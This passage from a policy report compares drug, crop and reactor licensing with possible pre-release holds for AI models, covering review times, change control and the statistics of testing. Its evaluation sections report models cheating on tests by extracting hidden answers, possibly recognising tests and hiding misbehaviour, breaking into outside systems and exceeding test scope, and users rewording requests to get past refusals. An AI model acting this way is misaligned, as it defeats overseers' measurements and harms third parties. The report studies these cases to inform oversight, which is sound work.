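| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (Tennessee Valley Authority) | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 months |
| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | March 2025 | November 2026 | 19 months |

These waits include the weeks that the NRC spends checking an application before the formal review begins. The Kemmerer permit was the first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade, according to the NRC (2026). Its formal review was initially scheduled to take 27 months, but officials completed it in 18 after streamlining the mandatory hearing, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. Clinch River best shows how expectations have changed. When the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility, applied for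 a construction permit there in May 2025, an official expected a review of about two and a half years and called that faster than some earlier ones, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TVA files for Clinch River SMR construction permit*, but the review took 14 months.

The 2025 order is probably not the only reason the permits came faster. Congress had passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, and X-energy's head attributed the early Long Mott permit partly to six years of reforms by Congress. TerraPower had spent years talking with the NRC before it applied, and the NRC had already approved TVA's site. A construction permit also settles much less than NuScale's certification did, because the owner must still get an operating license before loading fuel.

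Under a rule of October 2026, the NRC will also begin hearings on objections to a license while its technical review is still under way. These hearings often took years and used to begin only after the review had finished, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in about six months. The change could remove months of waiting without reducing the evidence an applicant must supply. Another new rule lets the NRC make more direct use of earlier safety authorizations by the Departments of Energy and War when a commercial reactor uses the same design. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a much broader, 553-page overhaul of licensing that the agency proposed in July.

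Faster permits have not yet brought power plants online quickly. Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott and expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). If Dow goes ahead, the reactors could start in the early 2030s. TVA has not announced a construction date for Clinch River and is still negotiating who will share the cost, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). TerraPower announced in 2022 that its Kemmerer plant would be at least two years late because the only commercial supplier of its fuel was Russian. That delay was as long as the wait for the plant's construction permit.

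### Which features caused the delay

The three industries share the four features only in part.

| Feature | Drugs | Genetically modified crops | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | Strong: a particular molecule, dose and use | Strong: a particular genetic change that the seed inherits | Mixed: designers can standardize a reactor, but many older plants differed and changed during construction |
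| Identifiable applicant | Strong: the firm that sponsors the trials | Strong for new traits, since a few large companies develop most of them | Strong: the utility that will own the plant |
| Slow physical tests | Strong: nearly seven years of human trials on average | Moderate: several growing seasons, plus safety studies | Moderate: experiments on fuel and components, but much of the review covers calculations and designs |
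| Control at the point of sale | Strong: pharmacies, prescribers and insurers | Strong for official seed sales and imports, weaker where farmers save or smuggle seed | Very strong: the state controls the site, construction and fuel |

Clinical trials caused most of the delay to drugs, because firms had to wait to see whether patients recovered, relapsed or died. The FDA could require these trials because it controlled access to the market. The AI Now Institute adds that doctors and insurers can still reject a drug that the agency has approved.

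Control over sales and imports caused most of the delay to genetically modified crops in Europe. Governments that disliked the products could refuse to vote for them, and companies had no other legal way into the European market. Field trials explain why a new trait takes several years to develop, but not why the EU approved nothing between 1998 and 2004. Farmers in some other countries planted illegally copied seed before their governments had approved it, so control over sales and imports works much less well where officials cannot monitor the seed supply.

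Control was also the main reason licensing could delay reactors, although here the state controls construction rather than sale. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a developer is unlikely to be able to create a new reactor outside the regulator's reach. A utility therefore had to wait for court cases, hearings and new safety rules to be completed, even when no further physical tests were under way. The largest delays at Vogtle came after it was licensed, during more than a decade of construction, and none of the four features explains them.

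## Fixed products and AI models that keep changing

A medicine can keep its approval for decades because every tablet contains the same molecule. The results of a trial on a few thousand patients therefore apply to tablets made ten years later. AI developers often revise or replace a product within months, so a regulator would have to decide how much the product can change before it needs a new approval.

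### What an approval covers

Every approval rule must define the regulated unit, meaning what an approval covers and which changes require a new one. In the older industries, the unit is a molecule at a stated dose for a stated use, a genetic change that breeders can cross into many varieties, or a reactor design that utilities can build at several sites.

Even drugs change a little after approval. Drug firms move factories and alter their manufacturing methods, and the FDA sorts these changes by risk. A firm needs approval before it makes a major change. It can usually make a moderate change 30 days after notifying the agency, unless the agency objects, and it reports minor changes once a year. This works because the molecule stays the same and chemists can check that the new tablets match the old ones.

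An AI model is more uniform than a medicine in one respect. Every copy of a weights file is identical, and a short calculation shows whether anyone has altered it, so a test of one copy applies to every other copy that runs in the same way. But most people use a product that combines the weights with instructions, tools and other software, and the developer can change each part separately. An approval that covered only the weights would let the developer change much of the product without further approval, while one that covered the whole product would require the developer to get permission for routine engineering work.

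### What changes after an AI model's release

The largest changes usually come from new versions by the original developer, but version numbers don't reliably show how large a change is. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 72.5% for Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December, looked like an equally minor update, but it scored 52.9% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. The two tests are not comparable, but a regulator who waived review whenever only the number after the decimal point changed would have missed the large improvement in GPT-5.2.

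Many more people can fine-tune a model than can build one, including the developer's business customers. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on 30 problems from a mathematics competition for strong high-school students from 8 to 15. Making the model also reason for longer before answering raised the score to 17. The test was small, but the improvement is large for so little training.

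Developers and their customers also write system instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message. New instructions can change a product's behavior within hours without changing the model's weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI said the cause was outdated instructions that had been active for 16 hours, not the underlying model.

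Tools and supporting software can raise a model's capability without changing its weights. Google reported in November 2025 that its Gemini 3 Pro model scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code. *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) reported a much larger relative gain. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of a set of software bugs when it had to write each repair in one attempt, and 12.5% when the researchers gave it software for searching files, editing them and running tests. Independent programmers can also write such software, so the company that applied for approval may have no part in the change.

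A regulator could allow for this by testing each model with the best tools available. The result would also cover the model with weaker tools, but not with better tools written later.

### How many reviews a 30-day hold would require

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each launched about five models that could count as a new leading model. Including smaller and specialized versions, they launched at least 27 text models between them.

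| 2025 | New leading models | All named text models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5) | 7 |
| OpenAI | 5 (GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2) | At least 20 |
| Total time on hold, at 30 days each | 300 days | At least 810 days |
| Average number on hold at once | 0.8 | At least 2.2 |

If a team of officials needed the full 30 days for each model, one team could just about review both companies' leading models, and three could review every named model. Officials would need some spare capacity because releases come in clusters. The two companies released at least six models between August 5 and 7, 2025. Even so, the workload would be small for a national agency.

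The number of holds grows quickly if approval also covers smaller changes. Suppose each company changes its instructions or supporting software once a week. That adds 104 holds a year, for a total of at least 131, with almost 11 in progress at any time. If a company also had to wait for one decision before submitting its next change, it could make only 12 changes a year instead of 52.

A developer can finish a new version before the hold on the previous one ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, and GPT-5.2 on December 11. A 30-day hold would have delayed GPT-5.1 until December 12, when GPT-5.2 was already finished, so OpenAI might have skipped GPT-5.1. Developers would probably respond to holds by combining many small changes into a few large releases, which would mean fewer reviews but make each one harder.

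Holding every change would also delay fixes. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found that it had begun to flatter users excessively. The company changed the system instructions two days later and started restoring the previous version the day after that. A review before release might have caught the problem, but a 30-day hold on the new instructions would have prolonged it. A sensible rule would at least let a developer return to an approved version without asking permission.

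### How the FDA handles medical software that changes

American regulation of medical software is the closest working precedent. The FDA clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which the applicant shows that the new device has the same intended use as one already on the market, called a predicate, and is "substantially equivalent" to it in safety and effectiveness. The applicant does not have to prove from scratch that the device works. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, reports that 96% of the more than 1,200 AI devices authorized so far took this route.

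*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 168 AI devices that the agency authorized in 2024. The median review took 151 days for the 510(k) route and 372 days for the De Novo route, which the FDA uses for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate. Even a 151-day review would span about two of the leading releases that either Anthropic or OpenAI made in 2025.

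More than a third of the predicates in that sample were not AI devices. Kim considers such comparisons meaningless, because a model that has learned statistical patterns from data works quite differently from an older device. He also points to the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that killed patients with overdoses after its makers reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. Similarity to an older product can clearly be misleading, but it is harder to judge how much testing applicants do today. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both the share of sick patients that the device detects and the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears, though firms may have sent the FDA more than the summaries show.

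The FDA has kept up with a growing number of applications. It authorized a record 331 AI devices in 2025, according to MedTech Dive, and its public list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

#### Reviewing the company instead of each product

In 2017 the FDA began testing a different approach, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. The agency would assess how a company built and monitored its software, and a company that did well would get a shorter review of each product. Nine companies took part. The agency collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, such as complaints, defects and how often the company had to withdraw an update.

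The Pre-Cert pilot ended in 2022, partly for legal reasons. According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency could not require companies to supply the extra information. It limited the pilot to fewer than ten companies because a federal paperwork law requires special permission to collect the same information from ten or more. The pilot had few products to test, and the agency still decided every real application in the ordinary way. It concluded that it could not run such a program without a new law.

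In the pilot, the FDA also found that appraising the company could not replace reviewing clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk ones. Good engineering habits make a safe product more likely, but they do not show how well a particular program detects cancer. Licensing AI developers would have the same weakness if it replaced testing their models.

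#### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a firm get permission for future changes when it applies to sell the device. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, before Congress authorized them in 2022.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. The firm first lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on more scans of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, and sets the scores each change must reach. Finally, it weighs the benefits and risks.

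The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and approves the plan only if it is satisfied with every listed change. Otherwise, it can authorize the device without the plan. After authorization, the firm develops a listed change and runs the agreed tests. If the software reaches the agreed scores, the firm records the results and releases the update without further approval. If the software fails the tests, or the firm wants to make a significant unlisted change, the firm will probably need a new authorization. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

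The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a serious lung disease from scans, have updated it in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The makers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular patient groups.

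Another rule stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the original manufacturer later changed under its plan. The manufacturer also cannot use a plan to give the device a new intended use.

These plans seem to keep most of the evidence, because the firm still has to produce the results it would otherwise have submitted, although officials do not see them before the update goes out. Only 28 of the 168 devices in Almarie and colleagues' sample had a plan, so there is little experience of how well firms follow their plans.

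The approach would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The maker of a lung-scan program can list the next few improvements and name a test for each, but a chatbot's developer cannot say in advance what the next version will be able to do or list everything people will use it for. A regulator could instead agree on tests and limits, and allow a new version to be released without a hold if its scores for dangerous abilities stayed below those limits. The protection would depend on how well the tests measured the danger.

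#### Generative AI in medical devices

The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images and can respond differently to the same question. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy but covers many of the changes that would also trouble a regulator of general AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such a device can change through its model, instructions, safeguards or sources of information. The FDA is considering options that range from letting the manufacturer document a change in its own records to requiring FDA authorization before the change is made.

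Many of these devices rely on a model from another company, which may update it without the device maker's involvement. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. It has asked how manufacturers could detect model updates, for example through contracts that require notice. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information for device makers to cite in their applications.

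The most important proposal the FDA is considering is to accept less certain evidence before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward, such as repeating the original tests at intervals or having clinicians check a sample of real answers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) supports the idea because a study before launch measures only one version, which the maker has to freeze months earlier. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications, so its clients would benefit, but its point about frozen versions is sound. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

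At least one manufacturer has avoided much of the problem by keeping the critical part of its product fixed. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model, in December 2025. It uses the model for conversation and a fixed set of rules to determine the medical response. This may explain why MedTech Dive still wrote in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

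The FDA has therefore kept legal control over changing software, partly by accepting limited evidence. The 510(k) route requires less proof than a drug approval does, though Congress designed it for devices in general and not to accommodate software. Change control plans are more encouraging because they speed up updates without dropping the tests. Kim sees a broader shift toward checking products after sale, and quotes a 2015 FDA document on "applying postmarket controls to reduce premarket data collection". If the agency adopts its latest proposal, generative AI devices will reach patients sooner, partly because their makers will have to prove less beforehand.

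### When a modified model counts as new in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets developers release a general-purpose model without prior approval but gives them duties, such as documenting how the model works. The European Commission therefore had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for a new one. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk change significantly. In practice the Commission looks mainly at computation. Under guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below this level.

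The fine-tuning experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues shows that the rule can miss large changes in a model's performance. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For the Alibaba model, with about 32 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens, this gives roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen chips running at full theoretical speed for 26 minutes could perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original. The fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's score on the mathematics test, but it would have needed more than 40,000 times as much computation to reach the European threshold.

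The original developer faces no such threshold. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), everything it builds from the same large initial training run legally counts as the same model, including versions it fine-tunes after release. This makes sense for documentation, which the developer can keep up to date. In an approval system, however, the same definition would let one approval cover every later version from that training run, however much more capable.

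*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying modified models by changes in their behavior instead. Such a rule could catch a small modification that has a large effect. It would also be more expensive to apply than a rule based on computation, because a company can estimate its computation before it starts but can measure a change in behavior only by testing the finished model.

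For high-risk uses, EU law also considers the product's purpose. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a company that adapts an AI system for a high-risk use may become its new provider. A firm that turned a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants could therefore take on a high-risk provider's duties without changing the model's weights.

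## Tests that take years and tests that take days

A regulator who has settled which version of an AI model to test must still decide how long to test it. For the older products, physical processes account for most of the minimum testing time. A drug firm can enroll twice as many patients, but it cannot make any of them relapse or recover sooner. A seed company can plant more fields but still has to wait for each harvest, and reactor developers have to test fuel and components physically.

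How long a test takes depends on how many trials it needs and how long each one lasts. More money lets testers run more trials at once, but it rarely shortens each trial. A trial of an AI model may take a few seconds for a question or several hours for a long programming task. A tester with enough chips can start thousands of trials together.

### How long outside testers have had

Developers often don't disclose how long outsiders had to test a model before its launch. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected cases where they did, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The testers include METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own; the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); and its American counterpart, CAISI. In a more recent case, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's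 Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it five tasks.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
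| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These figures show how much time developers allowed, which may be less than good tests need. Apollo Research, another outside tester, received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much longer to develop the right experiments. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks. According to AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, substantially new systems often need at least as long. Twenty business days is four weeks, which is more than any tester in the table had but only about one-ninetieth of the average time firms spend on human trials of a drug.

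Some testing can take place during development, so it need not lengthen a hold. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-4o from March 2024, while it was still training the model, and launched it in May. A drug firm cannot give outside testers a molecule it has not finished designing.

A shortage of testers could still cause a queue. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, and it stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It was ready to resume most of its testing only about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If British law had required those evaluations before release, every new model would have had to wait while the institute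 improved its security.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some level *d*, a tester needs so many clean runs that a model failing at rate *d* would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − d)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/d when d is small

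The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure therefore supports a rate below one in 1,000, and three million runs of an AI model without a failure support a rate below one in a million. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7/*d* runs, rather than 3/*d*, to support a rate below *d*.

A firm would struggle to recruit 3 million patients, but a developer that can do 10,000 test runs at once could complete 3 million ten-minute runs in 50 hours. Longer tasks reduce this advantage. With the same computing power, 3 million eight-hour runs would take 100 days.

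Developers can also search very many results. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked a case in which a Claude model broke into an outside organization's systems during a misconfigured security test. It then ran an automated search of about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. By September 9 it had published the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But the overlooked incident dated from January, so the evidence went unnoticed for months.

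Evaluations of dangerous abilities are often much smaller, probably because experts have to write realistic tasks and examine what the model did. The AISI test that led to the pause consisted of 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of them. Even if it had stayed within scope in all 43, AISI could have concluded only that the failure rate was probably below 7%.

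The formula also requires someone to choose *d*. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major framework for regulating AI specifies an acceptable failure rate. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion working hours. They propose that an authority set such a number for each AI system, along with the range of inputs it covers, and then use a statistical tool to check whether the system meets it. On small neural networks, the tool came within one percentage point of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. The calculation would therefore add almost no time to a hold, although officials might need a long time to agree on the number. The tool measures only accidental errors, so it could not show how well a model resists deliberate misuse.

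### Why a good result may not carry over to real use

The 3/*d* rule applies only if the test runs resemble real use. Suppose 1% of requests to a model are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on one in 100 of those. Its overall failure rate is then one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit that 3 million clean test runs seemed to establish. Running the same tasks more often would not reveal the problem. Even small differences between test requests and real ones can matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request switched leading models between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

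Unlike patients taking a drug, users may also look for ways to make a model fail. Someone who wants its help with a crime can keep rewording the request. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a program that makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the user then publishes the wording that worked, the old failure rate no longer applies.

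Models can also distort test results by cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

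The tests may also be too easy. The same month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities quickly. The model did too well for the tasks to show a limit, and METR said it would need to develop harder ones. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Testers can write harder tasks before the next model arrives, so this problem requires more work between releases but not necessarily longer holds.

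Some models recognize that they may be in a test and could behave better there than in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. METR found the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because it was easy to see and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehavior. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because the evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. More days with the finished model would not give them that access.

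A fixed official test could become less useful as developers learn to score well on it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers invest in whatever raises their scores. Keeping the test questions private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant only to generate hypotheses, but it suggests that a regulator who announces a standard in advance, which Henry and Ottaviani's model supports, should be careful about also publishing the questions.

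#### Harms without an agreed measure

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for and how to measure them. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance. Officials may be able to list the possible harms but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them, which the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty. Or officials may be unable to list the harms at all, which Carpenter and Ezell call deep ambiguity. They compare AI tests with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices, so running them more times would not have predicted the crisis.

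The lack of an agreed measure is a greater obstacle than the shortage of time. A three-year cancer trial can produce a clear answer because everyone agrees to count deaths. Regulators have no comparable count for the chance that an AI model will help someone cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect measures such as exam scores, simulated tasks and expert opinion.

### AI tests that are slow by nature

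Testing whether people do dangerous work better with AI than without it comes closer to measuring the real harm, but such a trial takes as long as people need to do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five laboratory tasks that modeled skills with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

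Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. But the researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance would require more than 600 participants. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have helped considerably or done slight harm.

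OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight weeks were over. The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on steps that required no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. A regulator who had held back the 2025 models until the results came out would have waited most of a year for an inconclusive answer that could not safely be applied to the next generation.

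Trials run on a computer are quicker and have given different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, on problems that took up to 13 hours. The two findings are compatible, because a person can get the right answer on a computer and still fail in the laboratory. A regulator might overestimate the danger by using only the faster trial, or miss a recent improvement in AI by relying only on the slower one.

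Assessments of what happens inside a developer can also take months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two earlier assessments, one from February to March 2026 and the other from August to October. In the second, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's own assessment of the models it had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time METR published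 the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date, Anthropic had released newer models.

Developers can also learn from real use while limiting who has access. In a staged release, they begin with a small group and admit more people if nothing goes badly wrong. Anthropic uses a related method that separates users by trust. Its *System Card* (September 2026) describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to anyone but blocks some biology and cybersecurity requests, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser limits and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted users lets many people benefit from Fable 5.1 while that uncertainty remains, whereas a hold would keep both forms from everyone.

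Monitoring after release can reveal rare problems that no tester imagined, but only if someone does it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI regulator that accepted weaker evidence before release in return for monitoring afterward would need a way to enforce the monitoring.

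### Whether immature tests justify long holds

AI evaluations are fast, which is a good reason to keep holds short. If the available tests take one to four weeks, a longer hold may delay the benefits to users without adding any testing. The 30-day window in current US reviews is close to what the European code recommends, so it leaves time to use existing tests thoroughly.

The case for a longer hold is that those tests prove little. If nobody can measure the main danger, a clean result after two weeks gives limited reassurance, and a mistake could do great harm. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. It also fits Carpenter and Ezell's account of deep uncertainty, although they warn that an imagined catastrophe does not alone justify the most restrictive response.

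A longer hold reduces uncertainty only if someone uses the time to learn something. Two extra months might allow a human trial, a staged release to vetted users or a closer look at the developer's internal records, but repeating the same evaluations would add little. Without an agreed measure of danger, officials could also keep extending a hold, leaving developers with the kind of open-ended wait that seed companies faced in Europe. A regulator could reduce this risk by tying any longer hold to a particular study with a deadline and deciding beforehand which results would permit release.

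## Who must apply when the product is cheap to copy

A regulator can delay a product only if someone applies for permission to sell it. People usually apply when the regulator can find them and they would lose a lot by going ahead without permission. Drug firms and reactor owners meet both conditions. Farmers with copied seed and programmers with copied encryption software often met neither, and someone who has downloaded an AI model is in much the same position.

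### Why drug firms and reactor owners apply

DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated that firms spend about $1.4 billion on each drug that wins approval, counting the drugs that fail. A firm can recover that money only by selling the drug openly for years at prices that a patent protects from competition. To get the patent, it must publicly describe and claim the molecule, so officials can learn who is working on what long before the firm applies for approval.

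Carpenter and Ezell point out that patents also make a firm's newest drugs its most profitable ones. Even a rich firm therefore depends on approvals it doesn't have yet, and would put them at risk by selling one drug illegally. Regulated firms also set up departments to deal with the agency, and the reports these departments file make the firms easier to watch.

Other companies can copy a drug, often quite cheaply, but each must also apply to the FDA for approval to sell its generic version legally. The company has to show that its tablet delivers the same active ingredient to the blood at about the same rate, and it needs a factory that inspectors can visit.

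Reactor owners are even less able to avoid the regulator. The owners of the Vogtle plant, for example, could not have moved it or run it in secret.

### Copied cotton in India

India's first genetically modified crop was Bt cotton, which carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to the bollworm, a major pest. The seed company Mahyco, a partner of Monsanto, began safety tests in 1997 and asked for approval in June 2001. The national committee that rules on such requests told Mahyco to repeat its field trials.

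During those trials, the environment ministry learned that farmers in the state of Gujarat were already growing Bt cotton. The company Navbharat Seeds had sold them the seed as an ordinary hybrid. Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001), a government press note, describes the official response. On October 18, 2001, the committee ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn the crop and to work out compensation for the farmers. A state official replied that the seed covered nearly 11,000 acres and that farmers had already picked the cotton twice. On October 31 the committee softened its order, telling the state to buy the remaining cotton as it ripened, destroy the seed, store the fiber, and burn only what was left of the plants.

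The committee approved Mahyco's cotton in March 2002. *Bt Cotton in India* (Manjunath, 2004) puts the number of field trials before approval at about 500. The government barred Navbharat from the cotton-seed business and prosecuted it, but other producers already had the parent plants and kept making the seed. *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2011) estimates how far the illegal seed spread, but its figures are rough because they come from industry sources and newspaper reports.

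| Year | Approved Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal share of Bt cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 57% |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 31% |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 16% |

The approval system probably increased demand for illegal copies. Until 2006 only one joint venture, half owned by Monsanto, had permission to sell the gene, and it charged four times the price of ordinary hybrid seed. Ramaswami and colleagues surveyed 160 growers in Gujarat in 2004 and found that good illegal seed cost about a quarter less per acre than legal seed and yielded at least as much. Illegal seed lost market share after 2005, as regulators approved more varieties and state governments forced the price of legal seed down by about half.

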